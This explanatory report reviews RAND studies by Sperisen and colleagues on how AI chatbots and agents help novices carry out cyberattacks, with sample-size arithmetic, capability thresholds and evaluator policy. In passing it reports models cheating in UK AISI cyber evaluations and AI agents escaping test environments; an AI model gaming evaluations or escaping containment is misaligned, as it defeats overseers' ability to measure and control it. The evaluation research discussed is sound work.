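# Policy conclusions from Benjamin Sperisen's RAND work on AI, cyberattacks and biosecurity

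## The RAND studies behind the recommendations

Benjamin Sperisen is a senior economist at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, where he works on biosecurity and AI policy, including evaluating potentially dangerous AI capabilities. According to his personal site, he was previously a research scientist at Amazon and an assistant professor of economics at Tulane University, and his academic field is game theory.

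Between October 2025 and June 2026, Sperisen and RAND colleagues wrote three papers that contain recommendations on AI, cyberattacks and biosecurity. The earliest, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), sets out a procedure for deciding whether to publish biological findings that someone could misuse. Sperisen is the third of its five authors. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, began the project on its own initiative and paid for it with gifts from Open Philanthropy and other supporters, and with operating income. The authors posted the paper as a preprint, without journal peer review.

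The other two papers concern cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), released on 28 May 2026, reports an experiment on whether AI helps less skilled people break into computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, commissioned it, and Sperisen is the third of ten authors. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), released on 25 June, reports the results of giving the same tasks to AI systems working almost alone. Sperisen is the first of its four authors, and RAND's summary names no sponsor. All three papers are joint work, so their conclusions are not Sperisen's alone.

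### The trial with human participants

Human uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than similar people do without one. It is hard to measure by comparing people who choose to use AI for hacking with people who don't, because the two groups probably differ in skill and persistence. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning participants by chance to a group with the AI or a group without it. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equal in skill and persistence, so the difference in their results measures the effect of having the AI.

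Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half with AI tools and half without. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on Capture the Flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which players break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps required for a complete cyberattack, in which every step depends on the one before.

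UK AISI was interested in attackers below expert level, so the researchers examined uplift separately by skill tier, particularly for novices and "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. In every tier, the estimated effect of AI on completing a whole chain was generally statistically insignificant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains in the eight hours allowed, with or without AI.

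A gap appeared on the easiest chain. Novices with AI completed it 18 percentage points more often than novices without AI, while the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that this may be "skill-levelling", a pattern from other studies in which AI helps the least skilled most, but they present it as limited evidence.

Their figures on speed point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than those without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but a comparison of finishers leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may change who finishes. If it helps some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the finishers in the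 AI group will be less able on average than those in the other group, and the speed figures will understate how much AI helped them.

The most informative result may be that uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI access gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on, and did not simply make them better at every task. Such uplift would do little to help novices complete a whole chain of steps. In a hypothetical five-step chain where a novice has a 70 per cent chance of passing each step they reach, the chance of finishing is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵). If only the first step's pass rate rises to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to 22 per cent. If all five pass rates rise to 90 per cent, it rises to 59 per cent.

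Results on the later questions also call for some caution, because only people who had passed the early ones could show any uplift, which leaves fewer people to measure. Participants also knew whether they had an AI, and those without one may have lost motivation sooner. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, another RAND-led paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) list such "expectancy effects" among nine problems they drew from interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies.

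Refusals also hindered the participants who used AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those, about 16 people or a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured commercial products with their safeguards on. An attacker using a model with its safeguards removed might have gained more, but the trial provides no estimate of how much.

### How an 18-point gain can be statistically insignificant

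A gain of 18 percentage points would be large if it were exact, but it is based on a small number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had 40 novices, which is about what 157 people would give if they were split evenly between two skill tiers and two groups. Suppose also that 39 per cent of the novices with AI finished the easiest chain, against 21 per cent of those without. In a group of 40, one extra success raises the completion rate by 2.5 points, so the gap can change substantially if a few more able people happen to be in one group than the other.

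The usual way to express this is a 95 per cent margin. For two groups with completion rates p₁ and p₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, it is approximately

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

With the illustrative figures, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 38. The result is statistically insignificant because that range includes zero. But the range also includes effects that would worry any government, since a gain of 38 points on a base of 21 would nearly triple the number of novices who succeed. Data like these rule out little except the possibility that AI makes novices much less likely to succeed.

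An experimenter would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 18 points at these completion rates. The AI half of the RAND trial had about 78 people, including both novices and technical participants. The trial was not small by the standards of the field, since the median sample was 110 across the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

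The comparison between tiers is even less certain. The conclusion that novices gain more than technical participants depends on the difference between an 18-point estimate and a 5-point estimate, each with its own error. If all four groups had 40 people and similar completion rates, the margin of error on that 13-point difference would be about 28 points.

Completion rates on the harder chains were close to zero in both groups, which is fairly firm evidence that the chatbots of 2025 took very few non-experts through those attacks. If 78 people with AI had all tried a chain and none had finished, for example, a true completion rate above about 4 per cent would be unlikely. The trial is much less conclusive about the easiest attack, where the chatbots' effect is uncertain but may have been substantial. Aguirre and colleagues still saw a need for precautions, and their recommendations include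 compulsory reporting by developers on the uplift that their models provide.

### The follow-up with AI agents

A trial like this takes months to run and more months to publish, and models change in that time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) cites UK AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would have slightly more than tripled between August 2025, the date of the newest models in the trial, and April 2026. Two models released that spring exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

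Sperisen and colleagues returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's product that runs a Claude model as an AI agent, connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved every CTF challenge, each in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and gave only minor help when a process hung.

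The result contrasts sharply with the trial, where almost every human participant failed the harder challenges with a chatbot and eight hours. The cause is less clear, because the follow-up made two changes at once. It moved from 2025 models to 2026 models, and from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that does the work. A person using a chatbot has to carry out each suggestion, notice what went wrong and describe it back. An agent does all of that itself, and it needs no encouragement to continue past the first few questions, which is where the novices in the trial seem to have gained most. Both changes probably mattered. Separating their effects would take at least one more experiment, either with 2025 models running as agents or with people using the 2026 models as chatbots. The answer affects whether safeguards should apply mainly to a model or to the tools around it.

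Not every run was a fresh start, which complicates the figures for time and cost. Sperisen and colleagues observed a model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. They treat this as a finding about real attacks, where a half-repaired system might be cheap to break into again. RAND's summary of the follow-up also reports successes without a success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably the models solved the challenges. By contrast, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, on a simulated corporate network, the model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security.

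### The step from agents to novices

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour without expertise. Their summary reports no new novice participants, so this is an inference. They reason that a novice should get the same result they did, because the agent did nearly all the work and they kept their own expertise out of the prompts.

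The inference is good and probably right for many people, but cybersecurity researchers have knowledge that novices may lack, even when they write plain prompts. They know the task is possible, can tell a hung process from a slow one, and recognise success. A trial would measure whether beginners could manage those small interventions. The first RAND study shows that people can have capable models and still get rather little out of them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installing the software daunting, though they expect chatbots to help.

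*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a separate study from 2026, did test novices. (A "script kiddie" is an unskilled attacker who relies on code that others have written.) In 101 attempts by 38 novices across eight scenarios, those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent range of 0.16 to 1.71. The gain is statistically significant, even though the study had only a quarter as many people as RAND recruited. Counting steps makes a gain easier to detect, because getting halfway counts as progress instead of failure, and so does having several attempts from each person. But an extra step is far short of a completed attack. The result lends some support to the view that novices benefit, but it doesn't test the stronger claim that an agent can take them through a whole attack.

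Sperisen and colleagues go further and call it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This assumption extends the results from practice systems to real ones. The practice challenges had deliberately placed solutions and no active defender, meaning a person or system that detects and counters an attack under way. The authors concede that testing only offence leaves out whatever AI does for defenders, and they call for harder tests for that reason.

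The first of those two differences now matters somewhat less. In December 2026, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, according to UK AISI, two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network without human direction, even though its builders had not planted a way in. Those models were newer than any in the RAND studies, the network was still a simulation, and the test measured what the models could do alone, not what a novice could do with them.

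## Developer testing, uplift reports and capability thresholds

Aguirre and colleagues make seven recommendations based on their human trial, four of which concern what AI developers should do, measure or disclose. They want developers to keep building advanced cyber capabilities without enabling new would-be attackers. They want researchers who evaluate models to make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments. They ask policymakers and regulators to require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. They also ask developers and threat analysts, who track attackers' methods, to build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity.

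### Restricting access and recording misuse

The advice to developers is hard to follow because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. OpenAI responded to this problem in November 2026 by releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker rated as high severity. Vetting fits the recommendation well because it lets defenders use such a model while keeping it away from novices.

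A developer's restrictions on its model work only until a comparable model is freely available. UK AISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on 70 narrow cyber tasks. It did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, including Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's follow-up. A developer can refuse a request or close an account, but it has no such control over a downloaded copy. On tasks like these, restrictions by the leading developers may therefore give defenders only a few months.

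Incidents in the database would be hard to classify. Anthropic has compared misuse of its models with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and found that the catalogue lacks many behaviours of the most dangerous users. These include having an AI run the stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used only about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do, but Anthropic gave it the maximum risk score because an AI agent coordinated the work. A database that recorded only standard techniques would have made the campaign look fairly ordinary.

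Correlations also do not establish cause. If attacks and AI misuse rise together, AI may be enabling new attackers, or existing attackers may simply be adopting it. Researchers need trials to distinguish between these explanations, and they need records of real attacks to learn whether trial volunteers behave like attackers.

### The case for compulsory uplift reports

RAND's summary gives no argument for the recommendation on uplift reports. The trial's findings suggest one, and Paskov and colleagues' interviews with people who run such studies provide much of the rest.

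The argument starts from the idea that the danger a model adds depends on how much more attackers can do with it than without it. A model that writes an exploit adds little if the attacker could have downloaded the same exploit, but a weaker model adds a lot if it gets beginners past a step that used to stop them. Few people would dispute this. Under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if AI adds something that existing tools don't, such as harm on a larger scale, at a lower cost or by a less capable attacker.

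The argument also assumes that tests of a model alone can't measure this difference. The RAND trial supports that assumption, since people with capable chatbots still failed most of the harder tasks. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) also supports it, although its result conflicts with the trial's. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a capture-the-flag competition. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents and less skilled teams had weaker outcomes, whereas novices appeared to gain more in the RAND trial. The teams apparently chose whether to use agents, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agents caused these results. But nobody could have predicted from a model's test scores which group would benefit.

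Another premise is that developers are best placed to produce the evidence. They have a model before anyone else, can switch off its refusals for testing, and can see how customers use it. Outside teams usually have to study models that are already on sale.

The argument for compelling developers to report is that they disclose too little voluntarily. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, often doesn't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. This shows that disclosure is patchy, but not that only a law could fix it. An agreed template might improve it a good deal.

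Finally, somebody outside the company has to be able to act on what it reports. A regulator could demand stronger safeguards, or defenders could patch the weaknesses that novices had newly learned to exploit. This is the least developed part of the case, because RAND's summary of the recommendation covers reporting but not what should happen next. Still, a duty to report is a fairly mild measure, and the evidence that model tests and voluntary disclosure leave gaps is good enough to justify it.

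### Cost, delay and self-assessment

Trials with people are slow and expensive. RAND's took about nine months from start to publication. One interviewee pointed out that researchers can't rerun such a study on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new participants.

Paskov and colleagues collected several ways to reduce the burden. Organisations could share a library of tasks instead of each designing its own, and researchers could use AI agents to find faults in a study before paying people to take part. Researchers could also study staged product launches by comparing customers who receive a feature early with those who receive it later. This method suits office software better than hacking, because very few customers are attackers and those who are hide their activity.

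An uplift law could also require automated tests at every release and a human trial only when the results jump or the product changes. OpenAI already follows a similar pattern, running automated tests on every model that its framework covers and reserving "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside evaluations, for cases that need more evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already suggests that companies do some of the preparatory work by looking for bottlenecks in cyberattacks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift.

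The speed of model development is harder to deal with. GPT-5, one of the models in the RAND trial, scored 27 per cent on a CTF exercise in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In November, while RAND's participants were still at work, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent. Even a single model can change during a study. An interviewee designing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model refused more requests after an update.

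Paskov and colleagues report a proposal that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Readers would then know which version a result describes, but that version would be just as old at publication as it would be without the guarantee. They accept that some policy questions change faster than any study can answer them, and suggest combining uplift estimates with forecasting and scenario analysis.

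Old trials still have some value. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) presents uplift research as a way to learn how uplift works and how different people use AI, as part of a continuing assessment of risk. RAND's finding about early-stage uplift, for example, gives a reason to expect that agents will help novices even after the 2025 models are no longer in use.

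Developers also have an interest in reporting low uplift. They could get a low figure without falsifying results, by setting a short time limit or recruiting people who had never used a chatbot. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when they are available and it thinks a release warrants them.

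The RAND trial shows one alternative, in which a government body commissions the study and an independent institute carries it out. Unreleased models are harder to test this way because outsiders need access inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes such access for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They are to examine safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but there is no obvious reason why a similar arrangement couldn't cover human uplift.

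### When "no significant uplift" sounds like safety

The most serious objection to uplift reports is that a reassuring one could make things worse. A developer could run a small trial, find nothing statistically significant and truthfully announce that its model provides no significant uplift. Many readers would then conclude that the model was safe.

Small studies are common enough for this to be a concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, several of which found no significant effect. One of them had eight participants. Untested attacks are also a problem, because finding no uplift on one route provides no evidence about the others.

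A regulator could deal with the statistical part by asking developers to rule out a harmful effect, and not merely to report that they had failed to find one. Suppose a developer could claim "no material uplift" only if the entire 95 per cent range for the gain lay below 10 percentage points. Suppose also that 21 per cent of novices succeed at a task, with or without AI. For an 80 per cent chance of passing this test, the developer would need about this many novices in each group:

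(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 260

Here 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent range and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of passing. The total is about 520 novices, more than three times the number in the whole RAND trial, even for a model that gives no help. Many developers would probably find it easier to add safeguards than to prove they didn't need them. That may be acceptable for the most capable models, but Paskov and colleagues warn that poor evidence can lead to needlessly burdensome rules or false confidence.

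A law would also have to define what it requires. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. Researchers use very different designs. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, one inexperienced person used an AI agent framework on challenges that 29 contestants had attempted the year before. Such a study can reveal a lot about how a beginner learns, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on beginners in general. A useful report would at least give the model version, the tools and safeguards in place, the participants' skills, the time allowed, what the comparison group could use, and the range of effects consistent with the data.

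### What US law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require public reporting of safety evaluations, according to Paskov and colleagues. Aguirre and colleagues ask for something narrower and more demanding. A developer can report a safety evaluation that involved no human participants, and Paskov and colleagues observe that current methods largely compare AI systems with each other.

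California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, also fits poorly with human uplift in cyberattacks. It defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and only where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A novice who follows a chatbot's advice step by step is directing the attack, so this help seems to fall outside the cyber part of the definition. An agent that does nearly everything itself might fall within it if the harm were large enough.

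The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't create the legal requirement that Aguirre and colleagues want.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A report on uplift is more useful if a capability threshold has already been set, meaning a level of dangerous capability at which further safeguards become necessary. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, and both involve "hardened" targets, which are systems deliberately made difficult to attack. The Critical level also refers to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

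| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI's 2025 framework requires | Models at this level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
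| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun to revise the document. The definition of Critical still seems to be in place. OpenAI repeated it almost word for word that month, and in November The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* described the level in very similar terms.

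Neither cyber level mentions novices, although OpenAI defines its High level for biological and chemical risks by the help a model gives them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber level vague and objects that it requires automation, when AI might greatly boost human attackers before it can automate their work. The wording is slightly more flexible, since "including" allows for other ways of removing a bottleneck. But both of OpenAI's examples involve automation, and a developer looking for automated attacks could easily miss a large gain in what people can do with a chatbot.

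### A threshold based on help to novices

RAND's summaries of the two cyber studies propose no capability threshold, but the studies can still help illustrate how one might work. For example, a developer could promise further safeguards if its product raised novices' chance of completing a multi-step attack on an undefended practice system by at least 20 percentage points.

On the harder attacks, the 2025 chatbots fell well short of that level, because almost nobody succeeded with or without them. The result for the easiest attack is less clear. Novices gained an estimated 18 points, just under the threshold, but there were so few participants that the true gain could easily have been above it. This result was too uncertain to show whether the chatbots had crossed the threshold, so the verdict would depend on whether evaluators had to prove that they had or the developer had to prove that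 they hadn't.

OpenAI took the more cautious approach with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. A developer that treated the 2025 trial the same way would have added safeguards against the easiest attack while the evidence was still uncertain.

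The 2026 agents would change the verdict on the harder attacks. Sperisen and colleagues saw them solve every challenge, but didn't test whether novices could get the same results. If novices without AI almost never succeed, the uplift is roughly the share of novices who can operate the agent (install the software, start it and deal with a hung process) multiplied by the agent's success rate once it is running. With a perfectly reliable agent, the uplift would reach the 20-point threshold if one novice in five could operate it. If the agent worked 60 per cent of the time, one in three would be enough.

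The threshold therefore depends only on a much weaker claim than that anyone who can install the software could carry out these attacks. The weaker claim is probably true, but the poor results of Hack The Box's less skilled teams are a reason to check it.

An autumn 2025 safety verdict on the harder attacks would thus have been out of date by the following April, even though the tasks were the same. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by covering new agents that substantially extend what AI can do and significant new features for existing models. OpenAI also treats any one-off test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. After UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it received an updated version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. A rule requiring new tests only when a developer launches a model under a new name would not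 have covered that update.

The test also has to match the user. OpenAI tries to measure what a capable adversary could get from a model, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. That is sensible for skilled attackers, who, as Anthropic found, increasingly build their own software around a model. But it can't show whether a beginner would succeed with the ordinary product. To find that out, evaluators need to test beginners using the agent as sold, with its safeguards on.

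Such a test could be much cheaper than RAND's original trial. Where novices without AI almost never succeed, evaluators don't need a large comparison group each time and can focus on how many novices succeed with the agent. If 20 out of 40 did, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so even the low end, about 35%, would be well above the 20-point threshold.

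## What government evaluators would need

How much a test of novices reveals depends on the tasks in it. Aguirre and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, the steps where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also want researchers to standardise benchmarks for uplift in cyberattacks and to develop tools for collecting and analysing the data. A public evaluator is well placed to do this work because it can run the same tests on rival companies' models, though Aguirre and colleagues don't assign the work to governments.

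### Why bottlenecks matter most

As an illustration, suppose an attack has three steps. Novices who reach them pass the first 90 per cent of the time, the second 90 per cent and the third 5 per cent. The chance of completing the attack is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 4 per cent

If an AI model doubled the pass rate on the third step, to 10 per cent, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 4 per cent to about 8 per cent. If another model made the first step certain, the chance would rise only to 4.5 per cent. But a benchmark that averaged the three pass rates would rank the second model as more dangerous, because it adds 10 points to a pass rate and the first model adds only 5. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions, so an average score could have overstated how much closer AI brought them to completing an attack.

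Bottlenecks are expensive to study with human participants because so few people get past them. An experimenter would need about 430 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share who succeed. Evaluators can run an AI agent hundreds of times for much less. They could use agents to look for likely bottlenecks and keep human trials for those steps, though agents and people won't always get stuck at the same step.

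A bottleneck can also keep evaluators from measuring a model's ability at later steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Starting some runs at a later step would help evaluators test that.

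### Saturated tests and active defenders

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. It can then no longer show which of them is more capable or how fast they are improving. After Claude Code solved every challenge from the human trial, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges may be approaching saturation. They think simulated networks of passive, vulnerable machines may soon follow, and they recommend tests with active defenders.

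UK AISI's results support them most clearly on short, self-contained tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite on every attempt. Those tasks would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more.

The simulated networks were still some way from saturation. UK AISI's company network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the updated version completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts on that network are too few to establish an improvement, but the updated version also completed another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Tests that were not yet saturated in May would probably become saturated soon.

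UK AISI also concluded that tests on undefended networks would stop distinguishing between the best models. Its own networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so a careless attacker could score as well as a stealthy one.

Adding a defender can greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model could always complete a 32-step attack unopposed, but each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who would stop it. The model would then succeed 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). It would succeed 52 per cent of the time if the defender noticed 2 per cent of steps, and 3 per cent of the time if the defender noticed 10 per cent.

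Sperisen and colleagues concede that tests against active defenders depend on the defenders' skill and are much more complex and expensive to build. Such tests are feasible, since Anthropic has entered Claude in competitions where it defends a network against human attackers who adapt to what it does. But these events typically last several days, and each group of people plays differently. An AI defender would be cheaper, and evaluators could use the same one each time, but they might learn little about how a model would fare against an experienced human team. AI agents also escaped from test environments in 2026, so evaluators running realistic tests would need to contain the models.

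### Comparing one test with another

A model's score depends partly on how much computing evaluators let it use. UK AISI limits each task in its narrow suite to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable over time, but the results understate what the models can do. On the simulated networks, UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which more computing stopped helping. Two evaluators who set different limits could easily reach different verdicts on the same model.

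Standard benchmarks would reduce this problem, but fixed tasks go out of date, in biology as well as cybersecurity. In another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks they examined were no longer informative, although harder ones still distinguished between the models. Evaluators could publish numbered editions of a benchmark and run a few models on both the old and new editions to make the scores comparable. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a method for scoring the difficulty of a whole attack scenario instead of its separate tasks, which would also help with comparison.

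Evaluators need tools for collecting data because a success rate can mislead. UK AISI found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Human trials need comparable records of what participants asked, which suggestions they couldn't carry out and where they gave up. Researchers could use these records to look for bottlenecks across many studies, even if each study was small.

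### Help for defenders and the case for patching

CTF challenges measure only how much a model helps attackers, so two models could get the same score even if one was far more useful for defence. UK AISI gave a small example of defensive use in July 2026, when its engineers used frontier models to find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. Methods that involved more human work gave more conclusive results.

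Finding a flaw is easier than fixing it without breaking something else. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 practice contests. Defending agents patched flaws 54 per cent of the time, while attacking agents gained entry 28 per cent of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 24 per cent when they also had to keep the service running, and to 15 per cent when they had to prevent every intrusion. Under these stricter standards, which are closer to what a company needs, attackers' and defenders' success rates did not differ significantly.

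Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that defenders may be unable to afford the most capable AI for all their systems, while attackers can afford to aim it at a few. Neither source settles which side gains more, but both give reasons to doubt that AI's help for defenders will cancel out its help for attackers. Tests of defence should therefore measure how often systems are repaired and still work, as well as how many flaws a model finds.

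Aguirre and colleagues advise companies' security teams to keep patching known vulnerabilities and to prepare for more persistent attackers. The advice is sound whichever side AI helps more, because neither novices nor experts can exploit a properly patched flaw. Persistence makes patching more urgent, since an agent can keep going at little cost when a discouraged novice might stop after two or three systems. If an attacker had the 4 per cent chance from the three-step example against each of 20 similar systems, the chance of breaking into at least one would be 56 per cent.

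Patching the original flaw isn't enough if an intruder's changes stay in place, because an agent can build on an earlier break-in, as one did in the follow-up. Patching also can't stop attacks on flaws that nobody has reported, and many organisations struggle to decide what to fix first. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the US executive branch work with companies to identify, prioritise and patch vulnerabilities, and that users of business software strengthen their defences within months.

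### UK AISI and its US counterpart

UK AISI's closest US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate under the new name. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI develop evaluations and standards, monitor AI progress and bring technical experts into government.

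Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the two bodies' money, staff and influence. Neither has direct power to regulate developers.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Build evidence on the risks of advanced AI to inform policy | Evaluate national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, assess foreign models, and help industry develop voluntary standards |
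| Access to models | Voluntary cooperation with developers, including tests before release | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including tests before release |
| Budget | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| Recent published evaluations | GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyberattacks (September 2026); safeguards for biological models (October 2026) | GLM-5.2 (2026); Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI (July 2026) |

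The terms of CAISI's May 2026 agreements appear to give it good access to models. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. CAISI could therefore study how much a model helps people when it doesn't refuse their requests, which the RAND trial couldn't do.

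The two bodies differ more in what they publish. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. CAISI's two recent assessments in the table are both of Chinese models, whereas UK AISI regularly publishes results on American ones. Transformer also notes that in documents on several 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities and mention none found by CAISI. That is weak evidence about CAISI's ability, since it may share its findings privately. But other researchers can't check or build on unpublished results, and a common set of benchmarks would depend on that work.

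IFP, a US think tank, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, which is close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre. Even $84 million may be too low because IFP assumes that evaluators can use their tests for many years before major updates, and recent cyber tests have become outdated much faster than that. Networks with active defenders will also cost more to build and run than the ones they replace.

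### Voluntary or compulsory federal testing

The Trump administration favours voluntary testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to recommend federal policy on risks that include cybersecurity and biosecurity.

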